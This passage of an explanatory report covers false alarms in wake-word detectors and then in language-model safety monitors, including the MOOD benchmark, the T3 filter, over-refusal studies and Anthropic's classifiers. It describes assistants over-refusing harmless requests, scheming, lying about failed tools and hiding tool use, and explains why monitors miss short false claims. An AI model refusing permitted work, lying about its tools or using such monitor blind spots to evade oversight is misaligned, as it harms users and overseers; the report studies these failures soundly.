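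This reduced the average error area on words with a shared vowel from 0.915% to 0.812%, and the area on all words from 0.490% to 0.472%. On LibriPhrase's hard pairs, it fell from 14.4% to 12.6% for recordings of about one second. But it rose from 2.22% to 2.44% for the group containing "three" and "tree", probably because of the near-identical synthetic pronunciations mentioned in the previous section.

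The method brought no gain on the full LibriPhrase collection, where the average recording lasts 0.63 seconds. Both the ordinary detector and the new one were trained on one-second recordings, and the ordinary one also did much worse on the full collection. The Google researchers attribute this to the mismatch in length. If they are right, training on near misses doesn't help much when the recordings are unfamiliar in some other way.

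Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Phoneme-Level Contrastive Learning for User-Defined Keyword Spotting with Flexible Enrollment*, train the detector to compare individual speech sounds. "Friend" and "trend" differ only at the start, so a single comparison of the whole words can hide the difference among the sounds they share. The method first finds which part of a recording corresponds to each phoneme in the text. It then minimises

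−Σ_i log [e^(sim(a_i, t_i)/τ) / Σ_j e^(sim(a_i, t_j)/τ)],

where a_i is the vector for a sound in the recording, t_i is the vector for its written phoneme, sim is cosine similarity and τ is a temperature. The sum over j includes all the phonemes in the training batch. Suppose τ is 0.1, and a recorded "f" has a similarity of 0.8 to the written "f" and 0.7 to "t". With only these two phonemes, the loss is 0.31. If the similarity to "t" falls to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.007. Training therefore pushes the two sounds apart even when the rest of the words match.

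Li and colleagues also create near misses without generating speech. They store an average vector for each phoneme and use these vectors to insert, replace or delete sounds in real examples. On LibriPhrase's hard pairs, comparing individual sounds raised the AUROC from 86.7% to 92.5% when users typed their wake word. Adding the artificial near misses and more pairs of similar words raised it to 95.6%. If users also recorded the phrase, it reached 96.6%, but the equal error rate was still 8.5%. Some of those errors are unavoidable because the pairs include "the prince's" and "the princes", which sound identical.

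### A second detector on the device

A phone can't run a large model all day without draining its battery. Apple's *Hey Siri* describes a small network that runs continuously on a low-power processor and wakes the main processor when its score passes a threshold. A larger network then checks the same sound. In the first iPhones with this design, both networks had five layers, with 32 units per layer in the small one and 192 in the large one. The small network can have a low threshold because a false activation only uses some battery power if the large network rejects it.

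Near misses are also useful for training the larger network. *Multi-Task Learning for Voice Trigger Detection*, another Apple paper, describes training this network on a large set of general speech and a much smaller set of examples that were difficult for an existing system.

Amazon's version passes measurements from the first stage to a small second network. *Monophone-based Background Modeling for two-stage on-device Wake Word Detection*, by Wu, Panchapagesan and colleagues, added scores for how well each part of a possible wake word matches 44 speech sounds. If somebody says "election" near a device listening for "Alexa", the part where the detector expects an "s" should match "sh" better. With these scores and a more detailed model of background speech, the system made 37% fewer false activations while missing the same share of wake words. The second stage removed 67% of the first stage's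 false activations. Wu and colleagues kept the hourly rates of false activations confidential.

### Why near misses pass both stages

Suppose the first stage accepts two sounds an hour by mistake, and the second stage rejects 95% of them. This leaves one false activation every ten hours. If the first stage accepts 98% of real wake words and the second accepts 99% of those, the device responds to 0.98 × 0.99, or about 97%, of real wake words. The second stage therefore misses about one more wake word in every hundred.

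The 95% rejection rate is an average over all the sounds that reach the second stage, and the rate for near misses can be much lower. Suppose that, of the two false accepts an hour, 1.9 are miscellaneous sounds and 0.1 are near misses, and that the second stage rejects 99% of the miscellaneous sounds but only 19% of the near misses. It then lets through 0.019 miscellaneous sounds and 0.081 near misses an hour. The total is still 0.1 an hour, but about four-fifths of these are now near misses.

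In a home where near misses are ten times as common, the first stage would accept 2.9 sounds an hour by mistake. A developer who relied on the 95% figure would expect 0.145 false activations an hour after the second stage, but the true rate would be 0.019 + 0.81, or about 0.83.

Multiplying the error rates of two stages underestimates the combined error rate if sounds that falsely trigger the first are more likely than others to trigger the second. This is the case for near misses because both stages look for the same speech sounds in the same recording, so a phrase that contains most of those sounds tends to score high in both. For some wake words in the soundproof-chamber tests described in the previous section, the company's server accepted about half of the sounds that had falsely triggered the device. Cortana's server rejected nearly all of its device's false activations, perhaps because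 the device had let through many sounds that were easy to reject.

### Recognising the owner's voice

A later check is more likely to catch a near miss if it uses different evidence, such as who is speaking. When iPhone owners set up "Hey Siri", they record five sample phrases, which the phone turns into vectors that represent their voice. The phone compares each later activation with these vectors and ignores any activation that differs too much from them. Apple found that this reduces activations by similar phrases as well as by other people saying "Hey Siri".

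In a later account of its system, Apple lists three kinds of unintended activation: the owner says something that sounds like the wake word, such as "seriously"; another person says the wake word; or another person says something that sounds like it, such as "cereal". Speaker recognition can help with the last two, and it should also reject most television dialogue, which caused many of the false activations in the field studies. But it can't help when the owner says "seriously", and it is less suitable for a kitchen speaker that guests are supposed to use.

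### Verification on a server

Some companies also check for the wake word on a server. Amazon's *Enable Wake Word Verification*, a guide for companies that build Alexa into their products, lists "Alex", "election" and "Alexis" as words that might wake a device listening for "Alexa". Amazon's server also tries to detect mentions of the wake word in media, such as an Amazon advertisement.

A server check protects users from unwanted replies more than from unwanted recording. Amazon's *Wake Word Verification Requirements* tells device makers to send the server the wake word and the half-second of sound before it. If the device wakes by mistake twice an hour and the server rejects 95% of those activations, the assistant responds by mistake once every ten hours, but the device still uploads speech twice an hour.

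If the server doesn't find the wake word, it discards the utterance. If it also detects the wake word in a near miss, Alexa handles the speech as a request and makes a transcript. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, even if users choose not to save recordings, Amazon keeps the transcripts for 30 days after the last interaction in a chat unless the user deletes them sooner. Amazon also has employees or other reviewers check "an extremely small sample" of interactions to improve its models.

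Faster devices reduce the need for this exchange. Apple's older system used a server to catch phrases such as "Hey Seriously", but Apple now runs all the checks on the device itself when the hardware is recent enough.

### Judging whether the speech was meant for the device

People usually follow a wake word with a question or command. If a device picks up "cereal is in the cupboard", the words after "cereal" are good evidence that nobody was talking to it. Device-directed speech detection uses this kind of evidence, and Apple describes three classifiers for it.

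One check uses the speech recogniser's alternative guesses about what the user said. A clear request tends to have one obvious transcript, while noise or distant conversation produces many competing ones. A second check uses only features of the sound, such as its rhythm and the level of background noise. Apple keeps this check separate from the speech recogniser, which was trained on so many examples of the wake word that it sometimes "hallucinates" it. The third check uses the transcript to classify whether the words are addressed to an assistant. It can also reject sentences that are merely about Siri.

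These classifiers are less likely to repeat the detector's mistakes because they use speech that the detector did not. Their main weakness is a near miss followed by something that sounds like a request, such as a character on television asking about the weather. They also need some or all of the request as input, so the device has already woken by the time they classify it. Apple's account gives no error rates for them.

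### Learning from the user's reaction

Saraswat and colleagues at Samsung developed a system that learns from users' reactions. It builds on the language model described in the previous section, which judges whether each activation was intentional. A user who says "stop" after an unexpected reply has probably experienced a false activation, while one who repeats a request has probably had a real activation blocked. When the user's reaction suggests a mistake, the system stores a short description of the conditions, such as the type of background noise, the number of words and the speed of speech. It adds these descriptions to the language model's instructions for later activations. The descriptions stay on the device, and the system keeps no recordings or transcripts.

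The system blocks an activation if the language model's confidence that it was unintentional reaches a threshold, so a higher threshold blocks fewer activations. The table compares the language model with and without the stored descriptions.

| Threshold | Stored descriptions | Unintentional activations let through | Clean requests blocked | Requests with noise or other problems blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
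| 0.85 | No | 44.7% | 6.0% | 21.0% |
| 0.85 | Yes | 56.8% | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| 0.90 | No | 74.6% | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| 0.90 | Yes | 59.3% | 2.0% | 6.5% |
| 0.95 | No | 97.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | Yes | 82.1% | 0% | 2.8% |

At a threshold of 0.90, adding the stored descriptions reduced both kinds of error. At 0.85, the system with descriptions let through 159 more of the 1,309 unintentional activations than the language model alone, but blocked far fewer real requests. It still made fewer errors of both kinds at 0.85 than the language model alone made at 0.90, so the descriptions didn't make it worse at telling the two apart. They seem to have changed what a given confidence level means, so comparing the systems at the same threshold can mislead. At the thresholds tested, however, a developer who wanted to let through no more than 45% of unintentional activations would have to use the language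 model alone.

The figures for requests with noise or other problems are also too favourable, because that test includes some of the interactions that supplied the stored descriptions. Saraswat and colleagues ran a separate test on 180 interactions from other sessions, all of which the language model alone had got wrong. The full system corrected 54% of them, which is a weak result, since tossing a coin would correct about 50%. The test couldn't show whether the descriptions spoil decisions that were previously right, because it included no such decisions. It also doesn't show that the system would work for new users, because the same users could appear in both sets of sessions.

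The feedback is ambiguous. Silence after a reply could mean that nobody is in the room or that the user is satisfied, and Saraswat and colleagues didn't measure how often the system interprets it correctly. A user who gives up after one failed request also gives the system no repetition to learn from.

### Who has to repeat themselves

A stricter threshold affects some users more than others. Suppose two groups' attempts at the wake word get scores that follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 3 for the first group and 2.5 for the second. A threshold of 1 misses 2.3% of the first group's attempts and 6.7% of the second's. Raising it to 1.5 increases these to 6.7% and 15.9%, so the increase is about twice as large for the second group, which already had more missed attempts.

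In the Samsung data, at a threshold of 0.85, the language model alone blocked 21% of requests with noise, unclear pronunciation or other problems, compared with 6% of clean ones.

*Personalizing Keyword Spotting with Speaker Information* (Labrador, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports equal error rates for Google's wake phrase among English speakers in four countries.

| Country | All ages | Under 12 |
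|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.74% | 4.98% |
| India | 3.31% | 3.70% |
| Australia | 0.78% | 1.07% |
| Great Britain | 0.60% | 1.85% |

Children had higher error rates in every country. The evidence on accents is less clear, because American speakers had the highest rate and the recordings may have differed in other ways. The equal error rate uses a different threshold for each group, so the table doesn't show how many wake words each group would miss on a device with a single threshold.

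López, Delgado-Santos and colleagues (2026), in *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me*, tested a Spanish wake phrase and found only small differences between groups of speakers. F1, a score that reflects both missed wake words and false activations, was 0.978 for speakers from northern Spain and 0.987 for both speakers from central and southern Spain and non-native speakers. But the test included only seven northern speakers, four non-native speakers and no children.

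López and colleagues also tried hiding random frequency bands during training, so that the detector would depend less on features of particular voices. They report that this narrowed the gap between age groups by 84% and the gap between accents by 40%. But the reductions calculated from the scores they list for each group are only 60% and 3%. Most of the narrowing between age groups came from a lower score for the youngest adults, and the score for northern speakers didn't change.

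In a study reported by VentureBeat, non-native English speakers regularly felt they struggled to wake Google Assistant. This is evidence of frustration, but it doesn't measure how often the device failed.

Companies may not notice such failures, because a device doesn't record the attempts it misses. Apple estimates false activations every week from a sample of real use, but it has to estimate missed wake words indirectly, from scores just above the threshold and from scores just below it on devices carried by its own development staff. Its test recordings used native speakers of each language. Neither method is likely to reveal much about people with foreign accents.

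Labrador and colleagues tried to help such users by adjusting the detector to a sample of the owner's voice. For Indian children, the equal error rate fell from 3.70% to 2.79%, but for American speakers of all ages it hardly changed. For people who had not provided a sample, the adjusted detector had an equal error rate of 39.5%. Including some examples without a voice sample in its training lowered that rate to 2.03%, slightly worse than the ordinary detector's 1.93%.

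## Unusual and borderline requests to language models

A chatbot's monitor can raise a false alarm for two different reasons. It may flag a harmless joke in Swahili because its training data contained nothing like it, or "How to kill a python process" because the words resemble a threat. Developers can fix the first error by training the monitor on more Swahili, but that won't fix the second.

### What counts as familiar to a language model

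The developers of the cat-and-dog classifier can list its training pictures. A large language model first learns to predict text from much of the internet, a stage called pretraining, so almost any topic, language or style may have appeared in its training text. Its developers then train it on far fewer examples of following instructions and refusing harmful requests. A model can therefore learn Swahili in pretraining even if its safety training contains none.

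Feng and colleagues ran into this problem when they wanted to test monitors on unfamiliar misbehaviour. Existing safety classifiers, which label conversations as safe or unsafe, have learned from so much data that researchers would have to discover several new kinds of misbehaviour to test them on anything unfamiliar. Developers would probably train their next models on these new kinds, and the test would soon be out of date.

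Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), restricts what the monitors learn instead. Each monitor starts from a pretrained model and can then train only on MOOD's own data, which consists of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe and 533,620 general examples of following instructions. Feng and colleagues kept seven kinds of misbehaviour out of this data:

- jailbreaks, in which a user gets the assistant to ignore its safety training
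- false claims about tools that failed or don't exist
- tool use that the assistant hides from the user
- insecure program code
- scheming, in which the assistant's written reasoning mentions that it may be under test and plans harm
- extreme flattery
- attempts to control the user by encouraging self-destructive choices

The last three pair ordinary requests with unusual responses, while in the others the request or setting is unusual too.

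All seven were probably described in the models' pretraining data. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little, because a model learns which behaviour is acceptable mainly after pretraining. Their results fit that view, since a classifier that caught 90.8% of the familiar kinds of misbehaviour caught almost no examples of some unfamiliar kinds.

### Perplexity and activation distance

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the text consists of n tokens (words or parts of words) w₁ to w_n, its perplexity is

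exp(−(1/n) Σ_i log p(w_i | w₁, …, w_{i−1})).

Feng and colleagues trained a language model to predict safe conversations and treated high perplexity as a sign that a conversation was unfamiliar. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was as uncertain about each token, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones.

Their other score is the Mahalanobis distance, applied to the safety classifier's activations, the numbers it computes in its final hidden layer. They treated all the safe training conversations as one class and used the activations at the last token, which are the only ones that reflect the whole conversation and the ones the classifier bases its decision on. Averaging over all the tokens worked much less well.

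The combined monitor adds a multiple of the unfamiliarity score to the classifier's own score:

S(x) = S_classifier(x) + λ S_unfamiliar(x).

Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar misbehaviour, so they needed no unfamiliar examples to choose it. The table gives their results for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model with nine billion parameters, at thresholds that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The average for the seven unfamiliar kinds can be calculated from the other rows.

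| Share of conversations flagged | Classifier alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar misbehaviour | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
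| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar kinds | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Harmless Swahili | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

The published averages, such as the 45.7% for the best combination, include the familiar misbehaviour. Without it, the best monitor catches 39.2%. The improvement over the classifier alone is seven or eight percentage points either way.

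An ensemble of five classifiers did slightly worse than a single one, with a published average of 37.1%, because its members nearly always agreed. In another model family, Qwen2.5, a monitor with 1.5 billion parameters and both unfamiliarity scores did slightly better than a classifier alone with 32 billion, averaging 36.7% compared with 36.0%. But adding both scores to the largest Gemma model raised its average by only 0.4 points.

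The benefit also depends on how many false alarms the developer will accept. When Feng and colleagues allowed a false alarm rate of only 0.5%, adding both scores raised the average from 33.7% to 35.5%. A company that can't accept flagging one safe conversation in 100 would therefore see a much smaller gain than the main result.

### Lies about tools that look like ordinary conversation

No method caught more than 14.7% of the false claims about tools, the hidden tool use or the insecure code. A model that rated each conversation against written principles reached that rate on hidden tool use.

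Perplexity fails here because it averages over the whole conversation. Suppose a model normally gives each token in a 200-token conversation a probability of 0.5, for a perplexity of 2. If the assistant lies in five tokens with a probability of 0.001 each, perplexity rises only to 2.3. If the assistant instead flatters the user throughout, so that half the tokens have a probability of 0.1, perplexity rises to 4.5. A false claim like "Your playlist has been created" after an error message is short and is worded like thousands of truthful replies.

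The Mahalanobis distance has a different weakness. When Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a larger classifier, familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Conversations about tools and code lay furthest from this line. The distance brought the largest relative gains on these conversations, but from a starting point near zero. Feng and colleagues note that a model can lose distinctions it didn't need in training, just as the classifier of planes, cats and trucks never learned to tell dogs from cats. The weighted sum may add to the problem, because a confident "safe" from the classifier can cancel out a large distance.

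One monitor flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations but 1.8% of insecure code. By this measure, a change of language is far more unusual than a security flaw, even though only the flaw is a failure.

More varied training data helped with some of these failures. Feng and colleagues trained classifiers on six of the seven unfamiliar kinds and tested them on the seventh. Recall on hidden tool use rose from 2.8% to 40.7%, and on scheming from 37.1% to 81.6%. On insecure code it reached only 1.9%.

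### What 20 Swahili examples can and can't fix

Even after Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used for the Mahalanobis distance, the monitor flagged 7.6% of Swahili conversations, more than seven times the rate for familiar ones.

Perplexity produced fewer false positives from the start, flagging 10.9% of the Swahili conversations. It achieved about three-quarters of the Mahalanobis distance's gain on unfamiliar misbehaviour. Perplexity probably flagged less Swahili because the underlying model was pretrained on Swahili text and could still predict it, whereas the classifier's activations reflect a narrower training set.

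Feng and colleagues suggest that a monitor could block a flagged response or report the conversation to the developer for review. Review is gentler on the user and also produces the harmless examples that the detector needs. But reviewers have to understand Swahili, or trust a translation, before they can declare a conversation harmless. Review also comes too late if the assistant has already sent private data to a stranger.

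Teaching the detector that Swahili is normal carries a further risk, because harmful Swahili conversations may look normal too, leaving only the safety classifier to catch them. The recall tests would not have revealed this because they did not cover Swahili.

### A filter that learns only from safe requests

Ganguly and colleagues replace the safety classifier with T3, a filter that learns what safe prompts look like and flags anything atypical. They assume that harmful prompts must differ from normal language. They report up to 40 times fewer false positives than specialised safety models, and steady results in 14 languages.

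T3 uses three encoders, models that turn a prompt into a vector. For each encoder, T3 draws a ball around every safe example, just large enough to hold that example's k nearest safe neighbours. It records whether any of these balls contain the new prompt, and how many do. It then draws a ball around the new prompt, large enough to reach its k nearest neighbours among the other prompts under test, and records whether any safe examples fall inside, and what share of them do. These four measurements from each encoder give 12 numbers per prompt. A density model or a similar method learns their normal range from safe prompts alone.

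The false positive rates that Ganguly and colleagues report for T3 probably measure missed harmful prompts rather than false alarms. They define FPR@95 as the share of safe prompts flagged when the filter catches 95% of harmful ones, but their figures don't fit that definition. In one test, T3's FPR@95 is 22.17%, which matches 133 of the 600 harmful prompts but no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. In another, it is 4.35%, which matches 2 of the 46 harmful prompts but no whole number of the 250 safe ones. The figures appear to be the share of harmful prompts that T3 lets through when it accepts 95% of safe ones. If so, T3 flags 5% of safe prompts in each test, and its advantage is that it misses fewer harmful prompts.

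The size of that advantage also depends on which system T3 is compared with. On one collection of hateful tweets, the paper compares T3's 3.5% with 61.7% for the "best baseline", but its results also show 10.7% for Perspective API, a commercial tool for rating comments. On Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, Perspective API did better than T3, with 14.1% against 17.2%.

Half of T3's measurements depend on which other prompts are in the test. When Ganguly and colleagues removed those measurements, FPR@95 on four benchmarks rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%. Harmful prompts from one benchmark tend to resemble each other, so a batch may form a tight cluster with no safe examples nearby. A single harmful request among thousands of ordinary ones would have no such cluster around it. The typicality test for pictures also worked better on groups than on single pictures.

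### Harmful requests can be typical

Some of the paper's results contradict the idea that harmful requests are unusual. Ganguly and colleagues applied the plain Mahalanobis distance to prompt vectors and got an AUROC of 0.27 on AdvBench, 0.22 on MaliciousInstruct and 0.23 on XSTest, three collections that include harmful requests. An AUROC this far below 0.5 means that the harmful requests were usually closer to the centre of the safe prompts than other safe prompts were. Many harmful requests are short, clear instructions, as typical safe prompts are.

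T3 can still flag some of these prompts because it can detect unusually high measurements as well as unusually low ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.97 on AdvBench, but only 0.58 or 0.68 on XSTest, depending on the version. On pairs of responses that human raters had preferred or rejected, no method did much better than chance. The preferred responses included profanity, and the two responses in a pair could differ by a single word. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that the method works only if the safe examples are in fact safe and the harmful ones lie in a different region, and they suggest passing borderline cases to a model that can reason about intent.

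T3 did better on harmful requests disguised as study questions, with an AUROC of 0.98. This is encouraging, but the test included only 46 harmful prompts. The safe prompts all came from a single collection, so T3 may partly have been recognising a difference in writing style.

The tests on offensive language raise the same doubt more strongly. The harmful examples were mostly tweets and online comments, and the safe ones were instructions to an assistant. A polite tweet also looks unlike an instruction, but the tests included none. As with ImageNet and photographs from other websites, a detector can do well by recognising where an example came from.

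### Why the two papers disagree about other languages

T3's AUROC varied little across the 14 languages, from 0.977 to 0.982. But Ganguly and colleagues used harmful prompts in each language and safe prompts from one general collection, so a filter that flagged all Japanese text would score very well on Japanese. They did not report how often T3 flagged harmless prompts in each language, the kind of error that MOOD's Swahili test measures.

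Language alone can't explain the result, since T3 did equally well on the English prompts. T3's encoders may also give it a real advantage. At least one was built for many languages, and such encoders tend to place a sentence close to its translation, so a harmless Swahili joke might be placed near harmless English jokes. MOOD's distance, by contrast, comes from a classifier whose safety training contained almost no Swahili. Running T3 on MOOD's 500 harmless Swahili conversations would show how much the encoders help.

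T3 and MOOD also cover different problems. T3 was tested mainly on offensive or dangerous prompts, while many of the failures in MOOD are in the assistant's reply to an innocent request, such as a lie about a playlist. A filter that reads only prompts could not catch that kind of failure.

### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

A language model can also produce a false positive itself by refusing a harmless request, which researchers call over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the example of killing a Python process, an ordinary step when a program hangs. It describes how safety training that increases refusals of toxic prompts often also increases refusals of harmless prompts that resemble them.

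Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trace part of the problem to the refusals in models' training data. A typical example contains a stock apology and an explanation of why the request is harmful. They found that the stock apologies encouraged models to rely on superficial cues, such as the word "shoot" in "Where can I shoot a good photo?" A wake-word detector that relies on the "ks" in "Alexa" has a similar fault. Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals while keeping safety comparable.

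Most of the test prompts come from two benchmarks. XSTest is a small set of questions written to look unsafe, and OR-Bench is a much larger one. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used 214 safe prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench. A language model labelled each reply as an answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and both kinds of refusal counted as errors.

Scores depend heavily on how the prompts were chosen. OR-Bench-Hard-1K contains 1,000 harmless prompts that widely used models tend to refuse. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), a model refused 53% of them before extra safety training and 66% afterwards. The 13-point rise gives some indication of the training's effect, but the 66% is a poor guide to how often the model would refuse harmless prompts in ordinary use. Results on the pictures that had fooled ImageNet's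 annotators are similarly a poor guide to how often a monitor fails to detect near misses.

A defence that rarely refuses ordinary tasks may still wrongly refuse borderline requests. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested defences against jailbreaks on science questions, mathematics and programming, and on XSTest. Two existing defences refused fewer than 1% of the ordinary tasks but raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points. The paper's own defence refused 0.74% of the ordinary tasks and 15.56% of the XSTest prompts. The unprotected model already refused 12.22% of the XSTest prompts, so the defence added only 3.34 percentage points.

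Models differ a lot in how often they refuse near misses, and the most cautious ones aren't necessarily the safest. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models, whose over-refusal rates on OR-Bench ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. The correlation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests was −0.03, almost zero. This suggests that some models are better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

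T3 did fairly well on OR-Bench, with an AUROC of 0.934. For this test, though, Ganguly and colleagues trained it on 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts, so the requests it learned to treat as normal included near misses. Developers can reasonably do the same, but the result doesn't show that a filter trained on ordinary requests would accept near misses.

### False alarms in commercial products

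A company can measure the share of real requests that its classifiers block, which over-refusal benchmarks can't. Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what its Claude models may help with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the original version increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The company's earlier paper, *Constitutional Classifiers*, had described the increase on real traffic as not statistically significant, but even 0.38 points affects a lot of people at the scale of a popular chatbot.

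The next version refused 0.05% of harmless requests, or one in 2,000, during one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. MOOD's 1% threshold would produce 20 times as many false alarms. The research paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, gives the 0.05% as a share of all production traffic, which is nearly equivalent if almost all requests are harmless.

Most of the improvement in cost and accuracy came from checking in two stages. A small classifier checks Claude's internal activations for every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more powerful system, which examines the request and the response together. Anthropic can therefore tolerate more false alarms from the first stage. Like MOOD's Mahalanobis distance, the first stage reuses the model's activations, but it is trained to recognise harmful content rather than to measure unfamiliarity.

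Classifiers that block few requests on average can still block many from particular users. Suppose one request in 1,000 is a near miss and the classifiers block 20% of those. Near misses would then add only 0.02 percentage points to the overall block rate, but a toxicologist who asks such questions all day would have about a fifth of them blocked.

Anthropic accepted many more false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" that blocks requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones. After researchers reported a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests.

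*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic blocked nearly all biology questions when it launched the model because it could not yet separate useful requests from dangerous ones precisely enough. Such requests sometimes differ only in purpose. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and a poisoner might ask about the same components.

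*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards also lowered Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Anthropic's early data showed the safeguards diverting requests in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests and some of the diverted ones were presumably harmful.

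In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, and diverted biology requests fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly get through, but the model still does not handle virology, toxicology or molecular design. Anthropic has not said what share of the remaining diversions are mistakes, so the 85% figure doesn't give a false-positive rate.

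When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a less capable model usually answers it, so a student whose question about cell biology is flagged by mistake gets a weaker answer instead of none. Anthropic runs the same kind of check on every request to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and intends users to see when a safeguard intervenes. Fortune (2026) reported that the company at first hid its safeguards on requests about developing advanced language models, then apologised and made them visible after complaints. Users who can't see that a safeguard has intervened may blame the model for a poor answer and never report the false positive.
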